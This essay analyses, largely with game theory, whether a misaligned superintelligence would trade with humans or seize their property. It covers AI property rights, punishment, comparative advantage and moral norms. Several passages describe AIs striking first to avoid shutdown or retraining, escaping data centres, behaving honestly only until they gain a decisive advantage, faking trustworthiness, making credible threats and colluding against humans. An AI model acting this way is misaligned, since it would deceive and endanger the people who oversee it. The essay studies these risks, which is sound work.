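A misaligned AI that needs something people own can either pay for it or take it. If paying were reliably the better choice for the AI, people could live safely alongside it even if it did not care about them. It would matter much less whether developers had given it good values.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks a superintelligence would often do better to pay for what it wants than to take it. An AI may do what a person wants because it shares the person's values or because it is paid. A paperclip maximiser could take a job, spend its pay on paperclips and never break a law, and an extraordinarily able one would earn more. An attempt to take over the world might fail, and somebody might discover the plan early, especially if the AI had to recruit allies. Barnett therefore wants the law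 to let AIs own property and sell their work. According to *Consider granting AIs freedom*, AIs without such rights might try to copy themselves out of the data centres that confine them or press people for more autonomy, and people would probably take either as a sign of danger.

One critic answered that even if owning property gets an AI more paperclips than owning nothing, owning property and secretly starting a pandemic might get it more still. In the critic's example, an AI shares a contract with people who are managing their part badly, and its wealth would double if they died. If it kills them, it has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would then be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times what it has now, so an AI that maximizes only expected wealth would kill them.

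Barnett replied that as long as humans controlled most of the physical world, a pandemic would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. He thinks that once people are too weak to retaliate, they will also be too weak to be worth attacking, as hunter-gatherers are now. This comparison isn't very reassuring, since hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to people who only wanted to farm it.

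### When people can punish theft

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what would stop an AI from stealing if it gave no weight to human welfare. In his basic model, humans own zinc that the AI wants for its paperclips. The AI can either trade for the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either do nothing or punish it at some loss to themselves, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity.

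Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose the AI gains 5 from trade and 8 from unpunished theft, but loses 10 if humans punish the theft. The humans lose 6 from unpunished theft. If punishing the AI would reduce their loss to 4, they will punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it trades and gains 5 rather than stealing and losing 10. If punishing it would increase their loss to 9, they will tolerate the theft. The AI expects this, so it steals and gains 8 instead of 5.

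The AI has the same goals and abilities in both cases. A harsher punishment wouldn't help in the second case. The humans could threaten the AI with −1,000 instead of −10, but it would still steal if carrying out the threat left them 9 worse off. They need a way to punish it that harms them less, or a punishment that happens automatically so that they can't decide against it afterwards.

The model also implies that people would tolerate small thefts. If the AI took zinc worth only 3 to them, they wouldn't spend 4 to punish it. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would be too expensive. In practice, people who expected many thefts might punish the first at a loss to discourage the rest. The model leaves this out because it includes only one theft.

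It also leaves out secrecy, which was the critic's worry about the pandemic. Suppose humans would lose little by punishing theft, but there is a probability *q* that nobody discovers who stole the zinc. Theft is then worth 8*q* − 10(1 − *q*) to the AI on average, which is more than the 5 it gets from trade only if *q* is greater than 5/6. An AI with a lower chance of escaping discovery would do better to trade, but a superintelligence might be confident that its chance is higher.

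### What an AI has to fear from people

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) points out that under present law, unlike in Thompson's model, an AI that trades still has something to fear. An AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts will help the company if the AI resists. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to strike first.

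Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with invented payoffs. Humans can ignore the AI or attack it, for example by switching it off or retraining it. The AI can ignore the humans or attack them by trying to disempower them permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

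If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

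Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change the outcome, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs might help a little. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better, leaving them with 3,500 and the AI with 1,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and the humans would prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, which would get them 3,000. This solution is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it.

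Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property (a tort claim). This is meant to let AIs benefit from peace and to give them something that a court could take away. Corporations already have such rights, though nobody thinks they share all our values. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

### Small bargains and the value of the future

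A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that broke it would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in return for computing time, either side could sue the other for failing to deliver.

Even without courts, people often keep bargains because they want to do business again. Salib and Goldstein describe a sale in which buyer and seller each gain 3 if both keep their word. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. In a single sale, each gains more by cheating, whatever the other does. But if they expect to trade repeatedly, and each refuses to deal honestly with anyone who has once cheated them, both can gain more by keeping their word.

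How much the future matters to a trader can be expressed as a number δ between 0 and 1, so that a gain in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same gain now. The number covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round. Call the payoff from cheating *T*, the payoff from mutual honesty *R*, and the payoff in every round after trust has broken down *P*. Honesty is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when:

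δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is what a trader gains today by cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's income then falls. In the example, the fraction is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. A trader with a δ of 0.6 would get 7.5 from honesty and 6.5 from cheating, but one with a δ of 0.4 would do better to cheat. Courts give even an impatient trader a reason to deliver, because a cheat who has to pay damages doesn't keep the 5.

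An attack on humanity is different from cheating on a sale, because the victims can't refuse to do business afterwards. Salib and Goldstein therefore compare the payoff of 5,000 from a successful attack with the total an AI could earn from trading. At 3 per trade, the AI would earn more than that after 1,667 trades. The humans would earn the same amount, so both would do better to keep trading.

This calculation gives the last trade the same weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein are wrong to say that discounting later trades would in general only mean that more of them were needed. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year, the series would be worth about 21,000 if it traded once a day. If it traded once a month, the series would be worth about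 700, and no number of trades would make peace the better choice. Their argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that trade with people often than for AIs that rarely do.

For trade to keep the peace, it must also have no known final date. If an AI could predict the day when people would have nothing left to sell, it would have no reason to hold back after that day, and people who could also predict it might attack first. Even when trade is worth more than war, each side wants peace only if it expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them without risk, would show that people's offer of peace was sincere.

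There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but trade may have reduced conflict by making people like or trust each other more, which wouldn't necessarily happen to an AI.

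The article is mainly about AIs of moderate power, which might win a war with humanity but would seriously risk losing. An AI might use its earnings to become more powerful than that, so Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not improving itself without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They concede that if the first AI to receive rights could already overpower everyone without risk, humanity would die whether or not it granted them.

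### An AI that nobody can punish

Thompson is more optimistic about very powerful AIs. He extends his model to three situations in which humans can't punish the AI and argues that, even then, humans would usually avoid the worst outcomes.

He first supposes that several equally strong AIs each control their own territory. If an AI takes everything from the humans in its territory, they will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Suppose taking everything is worth 10 this year but only 2 in every later year, while taking a moderate share is worth 6 every year. The calculation is the same as for the dishonest trader, so the AI will take the moderate share if its δ is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 1/2. The humans still lose part of what they make every year, and competition would no longer protect them if the AIs agreed to take equally large shares.

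In the second case, a single AI rules everywhere and people can't leave. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has a stake in its prosperity, because he can tax what his subjects produce. If he takes everything, they have little reason to produce more. With the same payoffs as before, a ruling AI with a δ of at least 1/2 would tax people instead of ruining them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. That may be right for an AI in full control, but one that expected its developers to replace it next month would have much less reason to be patient.

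This kind of safety would be grim, because the argument rules out only cruelty that doesn't benefit the superintelligence. Thompson says the argument also applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed its slaves, educate them and give them medical care if that increased their output.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take what people have. Thompson argues that people could still protect themselves by producing almost nothing until the AI paid in advance, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. The economist Peter Leeson describes a similar strategy in a model of west central African banditry. Suppose immediate delivery of the zinc is worth 5 to the AI after payment, and turning its attention elsewhere is worth 3. The AI will pay in advance if waiting for delivery leaves the zinc worth at least 3/5 of its immediate value. Otherwise it will ignore the humans,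 who will be poor but alive. However, this assumes that the AI isn't strong enough to enslave people and force them to work.

Thompson concludes that full-scale plunder requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI cares too little about the future. But all his cases also assume that what people produce is worth having. Suppose the ruling AI could seize everything for 10 and then replace people with machines that brought in 9 a year, while taxing people would still bring in only 6 a year. By the formula for δ, the AI would prefer to tax only if δ were at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 9), or 4. Since δ can never be more than 1, no amount of patience would make the AI prefer to tax. A patient AI would have more to gain from replacing people than an impatient one, because it would place more value on the extra income in later years.

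The same assumption matters for an AI that harms people, for example by polluting the air, without wanting anything they own. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but they could do so only if they had something it wanted.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

In a footnote, Thompson explains why an AI that was better than people at everything might still want their work. Its time would be so valuable for difficult tasks, such as designing nanomachines, that it would leave zinc production to people. This is the principle of comparative advantage, usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo.

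Suppose an AI's machines can do 20 repairs or make 60 meals in an hour, while a human can do one repair or make one meal. The machines are better at both, but they could make three meals in the three minutes a repair takes them, while the human could make only one meal in the hour a repair takes. If the AI gives the human two meals for each repair, both gain. The human gets two meals for an hour's work instead of one. The AI spends two minutes of machine time on the meals instead of three on the repair. If the human works ten hours a day, the AI saves ten minutes of machine time a day.

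This remains true as the AI gets better at both tasks, provided that its own time stays scarce. Salib and Goldstein note that an AI could copy itself, so it would probably run short of computer chips or energy instead. People don't need chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips might hire them for work that would otherwise use chips. But an AI that was short of energy would have a reason not to support people, because growing their food and heating their homes takes energy that it could use more efficiently itself.

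The calculation also leaves out the land that the human lives on. Suppose the AI could cover it with solar panels and computers that supplied another 120 minutes of machine time a day. If it drove the human off, it would lose the ten minutes it saved through trade and gain 120, so it would be 110 minutes a day better off. If the land could supply only five extra minutes, the AI would gain more by leaving the human there and continuing to trade.

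There may also be a peaceful way to get the land. The AI could rent it for 60 meals a day, which would take 60 minutes to make, and still gain 60 minutes, while the human lived comfortably somewhere else. Both would be better off than if they had left each other alone. But an AI that could take the land for nothing would keep the whole 120 minutes. The theory of comparative advantage shows only that both sides can gain from trade compared with isolation, not that the AI would gain more from trade than from theft.

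Using force usually involves losses, and Salib and Goldstein use an example with equal opponents to show how those losses leave room for a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40%. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. The same calculation is much less favorable to a weak side. If an AI is 99% sure to win, it can expect 79.2% from a war and the humans can expect 0.8%. They might still agree on a division that left the humans with up to 20.8%, but the AI could also insist on one that left them with barely more than 0.8%. As the AI's weapons became less destructive, the largest share the humans could hope for would shrink.

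For this reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people find ways to keep a war damaging for AIs. They mention a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Humans could manage fairly well without those chips, but an AI probably couldn't. The threat would work only as long as the AI couldn't first disable the system or build up its own supply of chips.

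### Sunlight, horses and ants

Yudkowsky disputes the view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that it might want all the Sun's light, including the roughly 0.000000045% that reaches Earth. He compares asking it to give up this light to asking Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send $77 to anyone who asked.

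Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people could buy the sunlight. Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a biscuit just because he wanted one, since he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to pay for Earth's share of sunlight, people would have to use it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with that light itself. It would be surprising if they could, because the superintelligence would be so much better at using energy.

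He makes the same point about labour with his comparison to the horses that went to the glue factory. They could still pull carts, and by the theory of comparative advantage there was still some work at which they were least bad. But that work was often worth less than the hay they needed to stay alive. The theory assumes that each side will survive whether or not it trades, so it doesn't guarantee that the market wage will be enough to live on.

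Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine that doesn't care about people at all. He calculates that sustaining the present human population would take only about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. So a superintelligence that cared about humans even slightly might spare them that much power. But it would do so because of its values, and the size of the solar system would matter very little.

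People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace replies in *We don't trade with ants* that the main obstacle is language, an argument Guive Assadi cites in *The case for AI property rights*. Ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted and what we would give them in return. AIs can talk to humans, so on this view they would not face that obstacle with us.

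Grace is right that a large difference in intelligence doesn't by itself prevent trade, but being able to talk isn't enough to ensure it. An ant that understood English might still be unable to grasp a complicated request, and people would stop hiring it once they had a small robot that did the job better. A superintelligence could presumably explain itself well to humans, but some of the work it needed might be beyond them, and it could build robots for the rest. Horses understood enough of what people wanted from them, but people still replaced them when machines became cheaper.

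### Whether theft would endanger AIs' own property

Unlike horses, humans own property. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects people to live on rents and dividends once AIs do all the work, so his argument doesn't depend on human labour having any value. He thinks that AIs with property of their own would respect ours because taking it would show every AI that its own property might be taken next.

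He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would win a civil war. Some of their residents may like Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and people who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing. He cites the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks abolished most private property in 1918. Russia's civil war also contributed to the collapse. Even without that war, taking nearly all farms and factories is a much greater shock to an economy than taking the property of a group that produces nothing.

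In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objected that AIs could avoid the danger by robbing only the unproductive, since such a rule wouldn't threaten an AI that still did useful work. Assadi replied that every AI may become obsolete as better ones appear. An obsolete AI with savings would be in the same position as the humans, and it wouldn't want to have helped set the precedent that the unproductive can lose everything. Filan thought that AIs might avoid this by upgrading themselves, which should be easier for a program than for a brain. Assadi asked why humans couldn't keep up as well, perhaps by copying their minds into computers.

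The reply about obsolescence is good if AIs expect others to treat them as they treated humans. But they might believe that being an AI protects them from such treatment. Owners have often felt secure while taking everything from a group they didn't belong to. In the American South, slaveholders denied property to millions of people for generations without coming to doubt their own title to land. Assadi thinks removing the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises. But the settlers, whose investment the economy depended on, didn't lose confidence.

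Assadi answers that there is no obvious reason for the opposing sides to be AIs and humans. He says there will be many kinds of AI, and they may work in the same companies as people and have more in common with those people than with some other AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights is the surest way to make them see humans as the opposing side, and he mentions the massacres that followed some slave revolts. He also doubts that AIs could agree on a joint robbery as easily as some people fear, since each would hide information from the others and might later break its promises. They could build a machine together to enforce their agreement, but one of them might secretly leave a flaw in it.

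He grants that none of this would restrain an AI powerful enough to act alone. If one machine could kill everyone and replace the whole economy within days, no other AI would be left to draw conclusions from the theft. He puts the chance of a sudden leap in AI software at only 5–10%, mainly because the researchers, human or artificial, would be limited to existing chips and data they generated themselves. If progress is gradual, he expects AIs to earn and save within human law for a long time and keep depending on it. But an AI might also become strong enough during those years to no longer need that law.

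Assadi's historical examples fit the view that gradual contact is safer. Amazon is far more powerful than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but it leaves him alone, and both are subject to the same laws. The closest example Assadi finds of a group profiting by taking everything from another is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where settlers with modern weapons met a people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with. A superintelligence that developed quickly in secret would be more like those settlers than like Amazon.

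Secure property rights would also protect people only to the extent that they owned property. A family that owned shares in AI companies might become very rich, but one that had lived on its wages would have nothing left to sell. AIs that needed land and electricity could legally outbid that family for both.

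## Whether doing business with humans requires holding their norms

An AI that depends on trade needs people to trust it enough to deal with it again. Some people hope that this need would gradually give it human moral norms. Whether that would happen depends on what trust requires, because an AI could be trustworthy enough for business in several ways.

A hotel cleaner who finds a guest's cash on the bedside table knows that guests expect her to leave it there, but a thief would know that too. She might leave it only when she thinks a camera is on. She might instead have a rule never to touch guests' money, whether or not she thinks a camera is on, because she would lose her job if she misjudged once. On her last day, with a flight booked, the rule would no longer benefit her and she would take the cash. Or she might leave the money alone because it belongs to somebody else, in which case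 she would also leave it on her last day.

A hotel cleaner can know a norm without following it, follow it only when watched, follow it as a fixed policy, or internalise it. A hidden camera can catch a cleaner who complies only when watched. But the hotel can't distinguish a fixed policy from an internalised norm until the cleaner no longer benefits from the policy, such as on their last day. For an AI, the equivalent would be the day it gained a decisive advantage over people.

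### What contracts leave out

Doing business with humans might require a lot of an AI because no contract covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares choosing an AI's rewards to writing a contract with a worker. A complete contract would state what the worker gets for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, describing them all would take too long, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. A deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, though buyer and seller would probably agree about what should happen in either case.

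Their main example is a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because its rewards don't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this implied terms.

A list of rules couldn't replace her judgement. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods, the vase may matter after all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can work out what a community would condemn, whatever its norms are.

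Joel Leibo and colleagues make a related point in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), crediting Gillian Hadfield with a critical part in most of its ideas. They argue that people mostly act on a sense of what someone like them does in a situation like this, without adding up rewards and penalties. What is appropriate depends on the role, so a remark that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. An AI that learned to act this way from human writing might well comply with human norms when nobody was watching, though the habit could fail in a situation no human had ever been in.

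Filling the gaps in a contract therefore takes a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't obviously require accepting the community's norms as one's own. The worker in the example avoids the vase only when she expects the community to punish her for breaking it. A machine could care only about those punishments and predict them better than she does.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people also punish themselves. Adam Smith described this as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". They suggest giving a machine something similar, by lowering its score whenever it predicts that a community would judge its action wrong. If the penalty covers only actions that people will actually condemn, the machine would not be penalized for breaking a vase that nobody finds. Designers could instead penalize anything people would condemn if they knew about it, which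 would give the machine a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching. The machine might still avoid the penalty by changing people's opinions, if that were easier than changing its own conduct.

### Honesty that nobody can check

Customers have more reason to care about a seller's motives when they can't check the work. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The owner can count repairs but can't easily tell whether the cars needed them, so the mechanics have a reason to mislead customers. A customer would be safer with a mechanic who didn't want to cheat.

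The economist Robert Frank built a theory of the moral emotions on this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a talented cook and a shrewd manager could do well by opening a restaurant together. But the cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could steal from the till, each without the other finding out, so each needs a partner whose conscience would prevent cheating. A partner who was honest only when it paid would steal, because the theft would go undetected. A conscience can therefore be profitable if other people can see it, and Frank thought they partly can, because guilt and sympathy show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

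Frank's argument is the best reason to think that business can require internalised norms, but it applies only to some kinds of business. Someone who buys bread or software can usually test it and refuse to pay if it is bad, so the seller's conscience matters much less. An AI could stick to work that buyers can test. It also has no face that could reveal dishonesty, and it can write a moving apology whether or not anything in it resembles guilt. Frank also didn't expect honest people to drive out cheats altogether, because when nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check and cheating becomes profitable again.

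In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined a Fool who believes that there is no such thing as justice, and that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replied that a society would have to be mistaken to accept someone who openly reasons like this, and would expel him when it discovered its mistake. But a clever Fool would hide his reasoning, so the society might never discover it.

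Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, discusses Hobbes's Fool alongside a story from Plato's *Republic*. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take over the kingdom. Glaucon, who tells the story, thinks anyone with such a ring would behave as badly, and that people agree to be just only because they are too weak to get away with injustice. Davis defends Hobbes by observing that people often miscalculate their chances of escape, and that opportunities to make millions by cheating at low risk are very rare. These are good reasons for most people to stay honest, but a superintelligence would miscalculate less often and might find many more such opportunities.

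Hume described a more careful cheat in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but takes advantage of the exceptions, so he keeps nearly all his promises. Hume admitted that such a man would be hard to convince by argument. He relied instead on honest people's dislike of treachery, and he noted that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation often give in to some temptation and ruin themselves. A machine might neither dislike treachery nor give in to temptation. It could pass for an honest trader for years if it cheated only when it was nearly certain of success.

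### Gauthier's condition for keeping bargains

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) tried to show that the Fool is wrong even by his own selfish standards. He contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps fair bargains with people she expects to keep theirs, even if she could gain by cheating them. She doesn't hold herself to bargains with people she expects to cheat her.

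Gauthier applies this to a single prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side has future business to protect. Esmaeili (2021) sets out Gauthier's derivation in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. A successful cheat gets 1 and his victim gets 0. Suppose that two people who cooperate get 2/3 each, two who don't cooperate get 1/3 each, and half the population are constrained maximisers.

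If everyone could read everyone else's character, nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, so he would always get 1/3. A constrained maximiser would get 2/3 when she met another of her kind and 1/3 when she didn't, or 1/2 on average. Real people are what Gauthier calls translucent, meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but without certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he cheats her. The average payoffs are then:

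- **Constrained maximiser:** She starts with the 1/3 she would get without cooperation. She gains another 1/3 if she cooperates with one of her own kind, which has a probability of *p*/2. She loses her 1/3 if somebody cheats her, which has a probability of *q*/2. Her average is 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.
- **Straightforward maximiser:** He also starts with 1/3. He gains another 2/3 if he meets and cheats a constrained maximiser, which has a probability of *q*/2. His average is 1/3 + *q*/3.

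She does better than he does if *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3, which means that *p* must be more than three times *q*. In general, if *c* is the payoff from cooperation, *n* is the payoff without it and *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, keeping bargains pays when:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/(*r*(*c* − *n*))

Honesty is harder to sustain where it is rare. With the same payoffs, *p* must be more than 11 times *q* if only one person in ten is constrained, and more than about twice *q* even if nearly everyone is.

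If Gauthier is right, a purely selfish agent could have good reason to become one that keeps its word even when cheating would benefit it. In the cleaner example, this is more than behaving well on camera. But it is closer to a fixed policy than to an internalised norm, because the constrained maximiser adopts the disposition for what she gains from it.

Critics have asked why she should still act on the disposition after her partner has delivered, when cheating him would benefit her. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and many philosophers disagree. For predicting what a machine will do, this dispute matters less than whether the machine can drop the disposition after its partner has delivered. A program that can edit itself might be able to, though a person brought up to be honest can't easily become dishonest temporarily.

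### How skilled pretence defeats it

Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1. A constrained maximiser averages about 0.47 and a straightforward maximiser about 0.37, so honesty is the better strategy. Now suppose that straightforward maximisers learn to imitate constrained ones and *q* rises to 0.4. The constrained maximiser's average falls to about 0.42, while the straightforward maximiser's rises to about 0.47. Constrained maximisers may also become more suspicious and start turning each other away, which lowers *p* and reduces their average further.

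Gauthier's model uses *q* both for a constrained maximiser's risk of being the victim and for a cheat's chance of finding one. For a superintelligence, the two chances could be very different. A superintelligence that nobody could fool, and that people always recognised as honest if it was, would average 1/3 + *r*/3 as a constrained maximiser. If it only pretended to be one, and fooled a constrained person with probability *s*, it would average 1/3 + 2*rs*/3. Pretending is better whenever *s* is greater than 1/2, however many honest people there are. If exposure would also lose the AI its future business, it would need a higher chance of success, which a superintelligence might have.

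*Translucent Players* (2016) gives a simpler condition for cooperation between players who care only about their own payoffs. Each player can give up *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. A player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and thinks that if he decides to cheat, the other will detect this with probability α and cheat as well. His expected payoff is β*b* − *c* if he cooperates and (1 − α)β*b* if he cheats, so he should cooperate if αβ*b* is greater than *c*. For example, if *c* is 2, *b* is 10 and β is 0.8, he should cooperate as long as α is greater than 1/4. If α is zero, he should always cheat. Such a player may always cooperate without valuing cooperation at all, because he thinks the other is likely enough to detect a decision to cheat.

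So people who deal with AIs have a strong interest in making those intentions visible. Gauthier held that it is irrational to neglect the ability to detect insincerity, since constraint benefits only those who have this ability. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest one possible test, which is whether an AI is willing to ask for human decisions. Human intervention hinders an AI more if its goals differ greatly from ours, so this willingness might be a sign of good goals. They note that an AI could cheat by asking often about matters on which it agrees with people and never about the others.

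Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may hold only for a single rational actor joining a population that follows simple rules. If everyone were choosing their character strategically, nobody could treat the share of honest people as fixed. This limitation would matter less for the first AI to enter a human economy, because most people's habits of honesty won't change quickly in response to it. It would matter much more if millions of AIs were adapting to one another.

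Gauthier's condition also gives little protection to people with little to offer. Suppose cooperation with humans is worth only 0.35 to an AI, compared with 1/3, as before, for having nothing to do with them. If half the population is constrained, *p* must then be about 60 times *q* for the AI to do better by keeping bargains. If cooperation is worth nothing extra, no ratio is high enough. Gauthier wants a constrained maximiser to hold out for nearly fair terms, because people who know that she will accept any small improvement will offer her nothing better, but holding out works only if the other side wants her cooperation.

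### An AI that rewrites its own goals

An AI might be able to offer something that people can't, by changing what it wants and letting its partners see the change. Everitt and colleagues mention that an agent could alter its goals so that it always honours contracts, which would make it easier to strike deals. Miller and colleagues develop this idea in detail. They argue that an AI would usually rewrite its goals only under three conditions:

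- It expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old goals.
- It cares how other agents treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

In their example, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI would gain 10 from her niceness and lose 4 by rewarding her. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she isn't nice and the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly rewrote its goals so that breaking its word counted as a loss of 5, it would prefer to give the reward and lose 4. Alice would believe the promise, and the AI would end up 6 better off by its old standards. This doesn't contradict the usual argument that agents try to keep their goals, since the AI makes the change to serve its old goals.

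Miller and colleagues begin with a story about an AI that wants only paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it might break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later, to reassure everybody else, it gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' wishes and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier for people to understand. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it becomes powerful enough to do so.

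This is the most hopeful version of the argument from trade. The AI in the story has internalised concern for people, because it would go on caring about them even after they could no longer reward or punish it. It took on that concern only to serve its goal of making paperclips. The story also explains why an ordinary reputation might not be enough. An AI that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, since it could win back people's trust afterwards by changing its goals. People who knew this would rely less on its reputation in the first place.

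Once such rewriting was possible, refusing it would look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare it to a spell that everyone knows would force you to tell the truth. If you could cast it on yourself before a first date or a criminal trial and chose not to, people would wonder why. AIs that wanted to keep other secrets could submit their code to a program that revealed only their goals.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI would gain even more by convincing people that its goals had changed when they hadn't, and they expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The whole argument depends on such evidence. People can't yet read a goal from an AI's code with any confidence, and if they still can't when the AI is negotiating, it has little reason to make a real change.

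### Sincere threats

Changes that make an AI a better bargainer don't necessarily make it a better moral agent. Sincerity makes both promises and threats more effective. An AI could rewrite itself to want revenge on anyone who refuses its demands, even if taking revenge would do it great harm, and then show people the new code as proof.

Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. If one visibly changes itself to hate any outcome that gives it less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make this change, they get nothing. An AI could use similar changes to make its blackmail threats more convincing, or to protect itself from blackmail by making itself hate giving in.

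Complete honesty might not suit it either. In another of their examples, an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will go away, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will only raid the surrounding fields. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak, and it will lose the castle half the time. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker will ignore its announcements and only raid the fields. If losing the castle is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 20, the AI would lose 50 on average by being honest and only 20 by being a known liar. A sensible AI would therefore choose the kinds of honesty that benefit it.

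Keeping promises isn't always good for other people. To examine what makes people keep agreements, Davis uses the example of two bakers at a fair who agree not to undercut each other. They earn $500 each if both keep their word and $250 each if neither does, but their customers would be better off if they broke the agreement. In another of his examples, a criminal gang kills any member who confesses to the police, so its members can rely on one another to stay silent. AIs that could read one another's goals would find it easier to keep agreements of this kind too, including agreements against humans.

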